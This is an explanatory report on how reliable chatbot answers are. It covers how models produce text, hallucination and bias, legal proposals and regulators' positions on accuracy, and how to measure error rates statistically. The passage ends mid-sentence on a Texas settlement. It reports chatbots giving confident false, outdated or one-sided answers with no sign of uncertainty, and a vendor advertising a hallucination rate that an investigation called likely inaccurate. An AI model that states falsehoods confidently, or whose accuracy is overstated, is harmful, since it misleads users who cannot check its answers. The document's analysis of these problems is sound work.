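# Reliability of factual answers from language models: measuring error and bias, and telling users about them

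## Why false or slanted chatbot answers pass for fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the words so far. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to ask about medicines, tax rules, historical events and each other. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, out of date or slanted, and these usually read just like the right ones. Regulators, courts and researchers have therefore begun to ask how accurate a chatbot has to be, how to check whether it is accurate enough, and what the company behind it has to tell users.

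That company may be a developer, which trains the model, or a deployer, which offers the public a service that runs on it. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. A bank that runs its help desk on another company's model is only a deployer.

### How a model produces an answer

In 2023 DP-REG, a forum of four Australian regulators, described how a chatbot produces an answer. Software converts the question, and in some systems the earlier conversation, into a string of numbers. The numbers go through a network of many layers, in which each node applies weights to its inputs and passes on the result. Software then converts the last layer's output back into text.

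A language model produces an answer one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Each run of the network gives a probability for every word or fragment in the model's vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Suppose someone has asked for the capital of Australia and the answer so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other words (the figures are invented). If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one answer in twenty will name Sydney, in the same sentence and tone as the answers that name Canberra.

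Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × P(word 3 | question, words 1 and 2) × …

Every factor concerns which word is likely to follow the words before it. None stands for whether the finished sentence is true.

The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model picks up many true things this way because reliable text often repeats true statements. But in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out that the same text contains falsehoods, jokes and fiction, and that nobody has consistently checked it for truth. They argue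 that a model's accuracy depends mostly on how often the answer appears in the training text. Models do well on questions with one clear, frequently repeated answer, and worse where the answer is rare, complicated or liable to change. Russell calls the apparent truthfulness of the answers a "happy statistical accident" in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, a plain summary of the same work.

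Truth can be an aim in the second stage of training, when people compare alternative answers and the developer tunes the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters can prefer factual answers, and developers can tune a model on authoritative sources. But Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which raters found assertive answers more believable and favoured answers that agreed with what they already thought. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), add that this stage involves human choices throughout, so there is no purely factual version of the model underneath. Researchers also have a statistical explanation for why some false answers persist even after careful training.

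Little corrects for this when a chatbot answers. The only check in DP-REG's outline is a filter for offensive or prohibited content, which some chatbots have. Newer services may have the model review its draft before answering, which catches some mistakes, but the model generates the review word by word, just as it did the draft.

When a chatbot searches the web, the service fetches documents at the time of the question, places passages from them beside it, and has the model answer from them. A passage that gives this year's tax threshold makes the right figure far more probable than old training text would, and the service can link to the page for the reader to check. But the model still generates text in the same way. A fetched page may be wrong, and the model may misreport a page that is right. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Bing's chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former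 British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot described a scandal anyway and linked to a Financial Times story about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, which it had mixed up. Models have improved a great deal since then, and one example cannot give a rate of error, but errors can still arise in this way.

### Four faults, and the terms for them

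An invented town called Eastmere, with an old bridge, is enough to show four different things that can go wrong.

A resident asks a chatbot when a bridge opened. It answers 1931, which is false, because the bridge opened in 1913. She asks about the toll, and it answers £2, which was correct when the model's training text was written but is outdated because the council scrapped the toll last spring. She asks how busy the bridge is, and it correctly answers 9,000 vehicles a day, but it links to a page about the architect that has no traffic figures. This last claim is true, but its source does not support it, so the link gives her no more reason to believe the claim than she had without it.

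Then she asks whether the town should replace the bridge. Every claim in the answer is true, but the selection is one-sided. It mentions that repairs were expensive last year, that the bridge closed twice in the winter and that drivers complain about it. It leaves out that engineers have found the structure sound and that a new bridge would cost forty times as much as a year of repairs.

A fact-checker would catch the wrong date with an almanac, and the outdated toll with a recent one. They would have to open the bad link to catch it. The answer about replacement would pass a sentence-by-sentence check, and only someone who knew what it omitted would object.

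The date of 1931 is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. The £2 toll is also one, but it has a different cause and needs a different fix. The answer about replacement may show bias, which is a systematic slant in what answers assert, emphasise or leave out. Bias can exist even when each statement is true. A single lopsided answer may be chance, but the service is biased if it leans towards replacement over hundreds of such bridges and many phrasings of the question.

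Statistical accuracy is how often a system's outputs match known answers. A chatbot that gets 870 of 1,000 test questions right has a statistical accuracy of 87% on that test, but may score much lower on a harder one. In data-protection law, "accuracy" instead refers to a rule that personal data must be correct given the purpose for which an organisation uses them. The UK regulator has consulted on how that rule applies to chatbots.

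A confidence score is a number or label, such as "80%" or "high", meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. A service is well calibrated if its confidence scores match its results, so that 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, the service is overconfident.

A service can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, its calibration is perfect but its accuracy is poor, and the score can't help users decide which answers to check because it never varies. A service that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is accurate but poorly calibrated. The probabilities a model assigns to words are not confidence scores either, because the probability of a correct answer may be split between different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra".

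### Why users cannot see the faults

A person who is guessing often shows it by hesitating or saying "I think". A chatbot learns fluency from language in general, so it also writes fluently about subjects on which it had little training text. Wachter and colleagues observed in 2024 that chatbot answers rarely included any sign of uncertainty, in words or numbers. They also cited psychological experiments in which people found fast, confident speech more persuasive. They acknowledged that the link between a chatbot's tone and its users' beliefs needed more research, and experiments on users' trust have since examined it.

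The chatbot format also removes clues about how far to trust an answer. A traditional search engine returns a list of sites, and users can judge their reliability partly by their names and by where they disagree. A chatbot may instead give one authoritative-sounding answer, which is why DP-REG considered chatbots riskier for consumers than search engines. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), the report of an expert roundtable, noted that models at the time rarely if ever gave sources. Links are now common, but readers have to open them to find out whether they support the claim.

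People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer. In August 2023, when asked for a pirate-style biography of one of the Oxford paper's lead authors, ChatGPT gave the wrong place of birth. He could spot the error at once, but hardly anyone else would have had a reason to doubt it. A notice that AI can make mistakes does not help much, since it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

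### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues think that small errors of this sort are a greater danger than the glaring ones. They call the text that contains them careless speech. To qualify, an answer must respond to a prompt that calls for facts, and an average user must be able to take it reasonably as truthful. It must also have at least one of seven defects:

- false or invented statements
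- reliance on a single viewpoint or school of thought
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that do not match the text they point to
- inaccurate summaries of a source

The definition requires no intent to deceive, which separates careless speech from disinformation. It is also so broad that it can cover an answer with no errors, and the authors accept that observers may justifiably disagree about particular cases.

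The immediate harm to an individual is a mistaken belief, often a minor one. The paper is mainly concerned with the cumulative effect on a whole society over years. Models favour the most common version of events, so minority accounts fade as majority ones spread. People post the output online, developers collect it as training text, and the next models repeat it. The paper compares this with the Scots-language Wikipedia, much of which was written by an American teenager who did not speak Scots and swapped words from a dictionary into English sentences. Few readers looked closely enough to object. When asked for Scots in a January 2024 test for the paper, ChatGPT produced accented English. As with damage to the environment, no single person suffers a loss large and definite enough to take to court.

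This part of the argument is a forecast. Much of the experimental evidence behind it, which shows that models deteriorate when developers train them on machine-made data, comes from images, and the authors say that a full account of the social harm is not yet possible. The effect on the public also depends a good deal on what people would have read otherwise. A chatbot that errs less often than the average web page could leave people better informed. But a few widely used models would repeat the same errors everywhere, and those would be harder to correct than the scattered mistakes of many websites.

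Existing law offers little protection against this kind of harm. European human rights law protects incorrect statements unless they infringe someone else's rights, and Wachter and colleagues found that duties to tell the truth apply mostly to particular sectors, such as science, advertising and archives. The EU's AI Act requires that users be told they are dealing with a chatbot, but that doesn't help them judge whether its answers are correct. In the United States, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites the view that publishers owe strangers no general duty of accuracy, though some courts have found liability for negligent misstatements of verifiable fact.

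The Oxford paper therefore proposes a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. The duty would apply to providers of general-purpose models, specialised models and commercial products that run on either. Providers would have to bring their models closer to established fact, draw on a representative range of sources, report publicly on how they do so, and consult the people concerned on contentious topics. The University of Oxford summary also lists openness about training data, and fact-checking and confidence scores built into the product. Truthfulness would rank above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit.

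### Who would decide what is true

The main objection to such a duty is that it seems to need someone with the authority to decide what is true. The United States had a version of this argument in the summer of 2026. In July the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about accuracy in AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith's note *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC states in the proposal that consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate outputs, and that a company is likely to deceive them if it steers answers towards other ends without adequate disclosure.

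Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the agency to withdraw the policy. They compare it to a federal agency deciding which newspapers had put ideology before accuracy and ordering those papers to carry a disclaimer. They warn that the next administration could use the same power against a model's treatment of vaccines or climate science. Their technical objection is that single facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but they see no clear way to apply the word to a model's behaviour as a whole, any more than to a search engine's ranking. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the agency that consumers value accuracy, but disputed its premise that models are unbiased until somebody interferes with them.

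*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards, acknowledges that the people who check AI statements will not always know which ones are false. It also distinguishes a narrow standard from a broad one, which would require AI systems to be well calibrated and not to mislead people with true statements. It warns that the broad standard is too vague to specify precisely.

Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose covers the procedures a provider uses to investigate, test and justify its model's statements. In the University of Oxford's summary, Mittelstadt adds that a few large companies already risk becoming the ones who decide which sources are reliable and what is true. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that having no regulation would be neutral, but someone still has to judge whether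 a range of sources is representative enough.

The strength of the objection depends on the fault. Checking when a bridge opened, or whether a linked page contains a traffic figure, doesn't require a ministry of truth. Deciding whether an answer about replacing the bridge left out something important takes judgement, and on abortion or immigration that judgement is political. Some requirements avoid the problem almost entirely. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which governs the models that federal agencies buy, requires truthful answers to factual prompts, but also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A provider's claims about its own service are even easier to check. If it says that 95% of answers to a given set of questions are correct, others can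 run the same questions.

A provider that addresses this problem must first decide how accurate the service needs to be for its purpose and who is responsible for that accuracy. It then measures how often the answers are wrong, publishes the figure, and tests the answers for bias. Next, it reduces the errors it has found and has the model decline to answer when its confidence is low. The remaining answers need confidence scores that match how often they are right. The provider also has to word and place a warning about the service as a whole, and show confidence and sources beside each answer in a form that people use. If a false answer still reaches users, the provider must correct it and may be held responsible for the damage. It must also tell users truthfully what these measures can and cannot assure them of.

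## Deciding how accurate a service must be and who is responsible

An error rate of 3% would hardly matter in a tool that suggests video game plots, but it would be alarming in one that gives advice on which medicines people can take together. A provider therefore has to decide what a service is for before deciding how accurate it must be. The provider also has to establish who is responsible for that accuracy, because many services run on a model that another company trained.

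### How the purpose sets the accuracy

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted in April 2024 on how accurate a service must be and who is responsible. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* distinguishes statistical accuracy from the accuracy principle in data-protection law, which requires an organisation to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct personal data that is wrong for the purpose for which it is used.

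How accurate a service must be depends largely on its purpose. A historical archive can hold a person's old address, but a court summons needs the current one, and an opinion need not be factually right at all. The accuracy principle in data protection law does not require a model to be right every time. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants a model to be as statistically accurate as its use requires, and highly accurate if it helps to make decisions about people.

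It gives two contrasting examples. A model that helps game designers with storylines doesn't necessarily need accurate outputs, even if it attaches invented facts to real people. A model that summarises customers' complaints needs accuracy in both senses, because the summary must reflect the complaint faithfully and the information about the customer must be correct. A summary can meet one requirement without the other. If a customer's letter misstates the date she closed her account, a faithful summary will put the wrong date on her file.

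Most services fall between these examples, and the ICO's rule for them is that accuracy matters more the more people rely on a model "as a source of information rather than inspiration". *Do you agree with the analysis presented by the ICO*, from the law firm Cripps, objects that users often want both at once. This is true of a general chatbot, which may write a bedtime story about a king and then give the date of his coronation. Creative businesses told the ICO that even the storyline example was too lenient, since a made-up story can misrepresent a real performer.

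The rule still holds, although the objection makes it harder to apply. The ICO looks at how people rely on the outputs, so a company can't lower the standard for a chatbot by calling it a creative tool when most of its users ask it for facts. The company can, however, find out which kinds of question people ask and set different accuracy standards for different kinds.

The accuracy principle in data-protection law covers only personal data, so a chatbot that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge does not breach it. Even a false statement about a named person may not be covered. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that whether such a statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. For other errors, a provider can use the ICO's method, but data-protection law does not require it to.

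### From a purpose to a number

Once a provider has decided what a service is for, it needs an accuracy target to test against, and a single percentage is a poor choice. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) gives the example of a spam filter. If 90% of incoming emails are spam, a filter that labels every email as spam is 90% accurate but useless, because it blocks every genuine message.

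The ICO recommends measuring different kinds of error separately. For a spam filter, precision is the share of emails labelled spam that really are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that the filter catches. Raising one often lowers the other, and the right balance depends on whom each error harms. If software that screens job applications lets through an unqualified candidate, the employer wastes an interview, but if it rejects a qualified one, that person loses the chance of a job. The ICO advises giving priority to avoiding the errors that carry the most severe risks.

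Some of a chatbot's errors also do more harm than others, although it doesn't sort things into two groups. Suppose a resident asks her council's chatbot whether she qualifies for a reduction in her council tax. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she does, she applies and the office turns her down, which is annoying. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't, she never applies, loses the money, and may never find out.

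Say the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 3% of them are wrong. The council looks through a sample of the errors and judges a tenth of them serious, meaning that a resident could lose money, housing or a legal right. Then:

- wrong answers a day = 10,000 × 0.03 = 300
- serious errors a day = 300 × 0.1 = 30, or 0.3% of all answers

The council decides it can tolerate 5 serious errors a day. That is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%, so it has to cut serious errors to a sixth of their present level.

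The council could do this by improving the assistant across the board. If a tenth of the errors were still serious, the overall error rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.5%, which would be difficult. Or it could reduce only the serious errors, perhaps by sending questions about evictions and benefit deadlines to a member of staff. Removing 25 serious errors but none of the 270 less serious ones would raise overall accuracy only from 97% to 97.25%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would think that almost nothing had changed, although the council had met its limit.

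The limit of five serious errors a day is a judgement, and it still allows 1,825 a year. To decide whether that is tolerable, the council can look into how often its telephone staff make the same mistakes, how many errors it could trace and correct before they did harm, and what residents would do without the assistant. It might find that the limit is too generous for questions about eviction and stricter than necessary for questions about library fines.

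The council could use the regulator's audit toolkit for the paperwork. Under the ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, an organisation records its target accuracy rates and its tolerance for errors in a test plan before launch. It runs the system out of public view, in "ghost mode", and formally reviews the results before deciding to go live. Senior managers sign off the results. After launch, the organisation logs every complaint about wrong outputs, with the response and its date, and looks for patterns.

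Managers who approve a limit of 0.05% for serious errors should ask how large the test was. At that rate, a test of 1,000 answers would contain an average of 0.5 serious errors, so finding none would prove very little. Passing a test at launch also doesn't guarantee that a service will stay accurate. The 2023 guidance warns that accuracy can decline as the people or circumstances change, and it ties the frequency of monitoring to the harm that a wrong output could do. A council assistant would face this problem every April, when new tax rates make previously correct answers wrong.

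### What developers and deployers each have to do

In the 2024 consultation, the ICO suggested several measures to stop people from relying on a consumer service more than its accuracy justifies:

- clear information about the service's statistical accuracy and appropriate uses
- monitoring, either of users' queries or of outputs that they share publicly
- research to find out whether users understand the information and follow it
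- labels that mark outputs as AI-generated or as not factually accurate, including hidden watermarks
- information about how reliable an output is, such as a confidence score
- retrieval, so that the service can assess an answer against reliable sources

Retrieval may make an answer more accurate, but labelling the answer as AI-written does not change its accuracy. Readers learn nothing from an invisible watermark unless other software checks for it.

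The ICO also divided the work between developers and deployers.

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Find out whether the training data are facts, history, inferences, opinions or AI-generated text, and document how this affects outputs | Consider how inaccurate data and outputs could harm people, and reduce the risk, for example by restricting queries or filtering outputs |
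| Matching model to purpose | Consider whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose, and use contracts or checks on usage to keep it out of unsuitable ones | Establish the purpose and confirm with the developer that the model suits it |
| Informing people | Explain the model's limits to deployers and users | Tell users how accurate the service is and what it is for |
| After launch | Research whether people use the model as expected | Monitor use, and revise the information and restrictions |

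Responsibility is divided according to what each side knows and can change. The council knows what its residents ask and which of its web pages are out of date, but it can't inspect the training data or alter the model. The developer can do both, but may never have heard of the council. If the assistant gives the wrong deadline because the council's page is wrong, only the council can fix it. If the page is right and the assistant still gets the deadline wrong, the developer is more likely to be able to fix the problem permanently, though the council should have caught it in testing.

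The council must still do this testing if it buys the model from a supplier. In its 2023 guidance, the ICO tells organisations to examine and test suppliers' claims about accuracy, and to agree regular reviews with them. The duty is heavier if the assistant makes decisions about residents, such as who gets a refund, rather than only giving them information. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the UK rules on automated decisions bind the organisation that uses the output to make the decision, whoever built the tool. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

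Developers who release a model for anyone to download have the least control over its later use. In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, the UK's digital regulators (the DRCF) tell these developers to consider the implications of that lack of control if they trained the model on personal data. They can't monitor how people use the model or restrict accounts, so they can do little beyond setting licence terms, choosing the training data and stating the model's limits honestly.

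### How companies answered the regulator

The ICO published its response in December 2024. According to its *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, 25 organisations replied, eight of them from the creative industries, along with one member of the public. Nine of the replies came through the survey form, and of those, four agreed with the ICO's analysis and four were unsure. There are too few replies to show what the industry as a whole thinks, but they do show what respondents disagree about.

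Almost everyone agreed that how accurate a model should be depends on its purpose, but they disagreed about who should be responsible for that accuracy. Developers argued that deployers and users were chiefly responsible, because only they define the purpose. A respondent from financial services replied that developers could not foresee every use but were still primarily accountable for the quality of their models' output.

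The developers' argument is reasonable for a service like the council assistant, where another organisation has chosen the use. It is weak for ChatGPT and other services that developers offer directly to the public, because the developer is then also the deployer and has chosen to offer a product that answers factual questions. The case for blaming the user is weaker still, because someone who asks a chatbot when a tax return is due has defined a purpose but has no way to tell whether the model is accurate enough for it. Courts seem to be moving in the same direction, as Cai observes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* about recent rulings in China, Germany and the United States.

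Developers also resisted the duty to know how accurate their training data are. Respondents, including a large developer, said that nobody could verify all the personal data in a training set because there is often nothing reliable to check them against. They also said that a model limited to verified data would perform worse because its data would be less varied. The ICO accepted that verification has limits but maintained that developers must understand their data and be open about them, because accurate data can reduce the margin of error even though they will not stop hallucinations.

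One law firm warned that if communication and disclaimers are enough to comply with the law, developers may put less effort into making their models accurate. The ICO did not name the firm, but Cripps gave the same warning in its own reply, where it described developers releasing inaccurate models with "lengthy disclaimers and usage limitations". In its consultation, the ICO says that a developer who can't foresee how others will use an inaccurate model should communicate the model's limits clearly to meet its accuracy obligations. A developer could read that as permission to publish a frank notice and do nothing else.

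The regulator's response did not answer the warning directly. The best reply its text supports is that a disclaimer must also fit the purpose. A notice that answers may be inaccurate can make sense for a storyline generator. With the complaint summaries, the deployer would be admitting that its model is unfit for the job, and should then choose another model or drop the plan.

The listed measures are plausible, but the ICO conceded that many had technical limitations or were new practices that nobody had tested robustly. It said it had received "little evidence" on whether they worked, and it asked industry to come up with better ones. A provider could adopt every measure on the list and still not know whether its users were relying on the right answers.

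### Whether the promised examples have appeared

Respondents from both the creative and technology industries asked for worked examples of what would count as adequate, both in assessing the risk of wrong outputs and in telling people about statistical accuracy. The ICO committed only to considering this for future guidance.

The guidance the ICO has issued since then does not seem to contain the examples. The 2023 chapter on statistical accuracy still draws its examples from spam filters, tumour detection and job applications, and now carries a notice that it is under review because of a 2025 change in the law. The audit toolkit has nothing specific to chatbots. The ICO (2026) consulted between March and May on draft guidance about automated decisions, but the draft covers only the rules specific to those decisions.

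In October 2026 the regulator published its expectations for developers of generative models. *Mind the gap* (Jameson) lists the topics as transparency, the legal basis for using data, people's rights over their data, whether models themselves contain personal data, and especially sensitive data. Accuracy was not a separate topic. On the same day the regulator announced that ten developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists changes such as clearer information about data use and stronger ways to exercise data rights, but no target or published figure for accuracy.

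Two further documents may help. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reported in June that the ICO planned a resource for public bodies that buy AI tools. The second is a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law has required the regulator to write since May 2026. Arnold & Porter expect it to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so an example in it would carry more weight than one in ordinary guidance. The Information Commission has replaced the ICO (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK Report November 2026*, 2026) and is now responsible for writing the code. A British provider that needs an accuracy figure before the code takes effect will have to set its own and write down the reasons.

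### What EU and Chinese law require

The EU's AI Act has a more explicit accuracy duty, but it covers fewer services. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it gives no percentage. The provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must state in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

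Article 13 also requires those instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For the council assistant, this would mean a statement such as "97% correct on 2,000 questions about local services, lower for questions about housing law". Respondents wanted something close to this from the ICO, although under the Act the information goes to the deployer, so members of the public would have to learn of it from someone else.

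These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

An ordinary chatbot that answers general questions is not high-risk. A French town could offer residents an assistant that explains the benefit rules without coming under Article 15, but if it used the assistant to assess who was eligible for essential benefits, the system would be high-risk. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, so a deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the responsibilities that the table above assigns to developers.

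The company that trains a general-purpose model has a lighter duty. Since August 2025, it has had to inform businesses building on the model of its capabilities and limitations. The Act does not set an accuracy level for the model itself.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover ordinary chatbots because they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. This is a duty to make an effort; the final text dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the content itself be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed. Article 7 also requires providers to improve the truthfulness and accuracy of training data. The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer a model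 through a programming interface as well as to those with their own chatbot, so a company is unlikely to avoid these duties by arguing that it only supplies the model.

The Chinese clause is the broadest of these rules and the hardest to check a service against, because it has no declared figure that anyone could test. The same article also includes a duty to uphold "core socialist values", so a regulator that enforces both will not always judge accuracy by checking facts.

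An ordinary chatbot in the UK or the EU must satisfy data-protection law's accuracy principle when it makes factual statements about people. General consumer law also applies, as Italian cases about warnings have shown. Neither data-protection law nor the AI Act sets a level of accuracy for the chatbot's answers on subjects such as bridges, medicines and tax. Providers that set their own level do so mainly because their users need it.

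### The accuracy paradox

Some critics think regulators put too much weight on accuracy. They argue that pursuing accuracy alone can increase misplaced trust, an objection known as the accuracy paradox. As a service gets more answers right, its users stop checking them, so the remaining errors do more harm.

The council's figures can test this. The harm depends on how many serious errors residents fail to catch:

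errors that get through = errors made × share that users fail to catch

Suppose the council cuts serious errors from 30 a day to 10. If residents used to catch half of them, they missed 15 a day. Even if they now stop checking, they miss only 10, so they are better off. But if they used to catch 80%, they missed only 6 a day. If they now check less and catch just 10%, they miss 9, and the more accurate service does more damage than the old one.

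More generally, cutting errors to a third can backfire only if users were previously catching more than two-thirds of them. That could well be true of lawyers who look up every case a research tool cites. It is much less likely to be true of people who ask a public chatbot about something they don't know, so greater accuracy will nearly always help them. But a service with a good reputation attracts more questions, and riskier ones, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. Whether that leaves people worse off depends on where they would otherwise have looked for answers.

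The critics have a stronger, related argument that a score for factual accuracy misses answers that mislead without saying anything false. The assistant might correctly tell a resident that she qualifies for a tax reduction but leave out that she must apply by Friday. The council can deal with this case by marking an answer wrong if it omits something that would change what the resident should do. That rule helps less with slanted answers on contested questions, where the markers may disagree. The ICO's 2023 guidance similarly warns that a system can look highly accurate when it merely reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data.

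The paradox is therefore a good reason to add a second target while keeping the first. The council would need to count the errors that the assistant makes and find out how many of them residents accept. Of the measures on the ICO's list, user research comes closest to showing this, provided the researchers watch what people do with wrong answers as well as asking whether they understood the notice.

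## Measuring how often answers are wrong and publishing the figure

The council has decided it can tolerate five serious errors a day, or 0.05% of answers. To find out whether its assistant meets that limit, people have to check a sample of answers. The result depends on which questions they pick, what they count as an error and how many answers they check. Published tests of chatbots differ in the same ways. On one, the best current model has an error rate of 12% or 57%, depending on what the tester divides the errors by.

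### Questions, reference answers and markers

The best test questions are ones people have really asked. The council can draw 1,000 at random from the assistant's logs, remove names and addresses, and keep the vague wording and spelling mistakes. Staff who invent questions tend to write clear ones about rules they already know. A new service has no logs, but emails and call records are enough for a first test.

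A random sample will contain few questions about rare, risky subjects such as eviction. The council can sample extra questions on those subjects, as long as it weights each subject by its actual share of all questions when calculating the overall error rate.

Someone who knows the rules then writes a reference answer to each question, before seeing what the assistant wrote. The reference answer needs a source and a date, and it should list any details whose omission would make an answer wrong, such as Friday's deadline. Some questions have no single right answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the test of that name. Software drafted the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A council can't revise its residents' questions this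 way, so it should keep the vague ones and accept a reply in which the assistant asks the resident which benefit she means.

The council also has to decide whether to count wrong claims or wrong answers. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82%. The error rate is therefore 2% if the council counts claims and about 18% if it counts answers. The rate for whole answers is fairer to publish because residents act on whole answers, although counting claims helps staff find what needs fixing. The council needs to count links separately, because a marker has to open each one to check whether the page supports the claim.

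For every wrong answer, the marker records whether it is serious by the council's definition. Two people should mark part of the sample separately, to show whether the rules for marking are clear enough. Say they each mark 200 answers and fail 10, but only 5 of those are the same answers. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, which sounds excellent until one notices that they agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that either of them failed. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement with what chance alone would produce:

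kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two markers who each failed 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The observed agreement of 95% therefore gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The council should rewrite its marking rules before it relies on these two markers.

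Markers' mistakes matter most when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a marker catches 90% of them but also marks 2% of the right answers as wrong. She will report 27 real errors and about 19 false alarms, an error rate of 4.6% when the true rate is 3%. Checking every answer marked wrong a second time would remove most of the false alarms.

Many testers use another language model as the marker because it is cheap and fast. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human marking and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks matched the human marks most closely. That works well for their questions, which have short, exact answers such as a date or a number. For long answers about housing law, the council would also need people to mark a good part of the sample, and would have to report how often the model agreed with them.

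### How many answers to check

Suppose the council checks 1,000 answers and finds 30 errors. The measured rate is 3%, but another 1,000 answers would probably have given a slightly different one. A 95% interval shows how much the result could be off by chance: if the council repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an error rate p in a sample of n answers, Wilson's formula, which copes well with small rates, gives:

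interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 3% of a sample of 1,000 answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%. At 10,000 answers a day, that is between 210 and 430 wrong answers daily.

Three of the 30 errors were serious. That is 0.3% of answers, with an interval from 0.1% to 0.9%, so the assistant could be making anywhere from 10 to nearly 90 serious errors a day. The test shows that the rate of serious errors is above the council's limit of 0.05%, but gives only a rough idea of how far above.

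The council now sends questions about evictions and benefit deadlines to staff, checks another 1,000 answers and finds no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could plausibly still be as high as about 0.3%, the rate the council started with. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no serious errors in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to 3 ÷ n, or 0.3% for 1,000 answers. An assistant that had not improved would produce no serious errors in such a check about one time in twenty.

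To support a claim of 0.05%, the council needs to check 3 ÷ 0.0005, or about 6,000, answers and find no serious errors. If it finds one, it needs about 9,500 answers. An assistant that made only two serious errors a day would be well within the limit, but it would still have about a 70% chance of failing the zero-error test by making at least one in 6,000 answers. The council should therefore decide in advance how many answers it will check and how many errors it will allow, because checking until the numbers look good would not support the claim.

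The council can check fewer answers if it knows where the serious errors occur. Suppose a tenth of questions concern benefits, housing and debt, and wrong answers to the rest can't do serious harm. A limit of 0.05% across all answers then equals a limit of 0.5% on those three subjects, and checking about 600 answers on them without finding a serious error would support it. This depends on wrong answers on other subjects doing no serious harm, so the council still has to check some of those answers too.

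These calculations all assume that the answers are independent. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but covers only 100 subjects, and an assistant that has learned the wrong eviction rule will probably answer wrongly all ten times. The correct interval is then much wider than the one the formula gives.

### An advertised rate of one in 100,000

The same arithmetic made a dispute in Texas hard to settle on the facts. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. He said an investigation had found that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were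 using the software.

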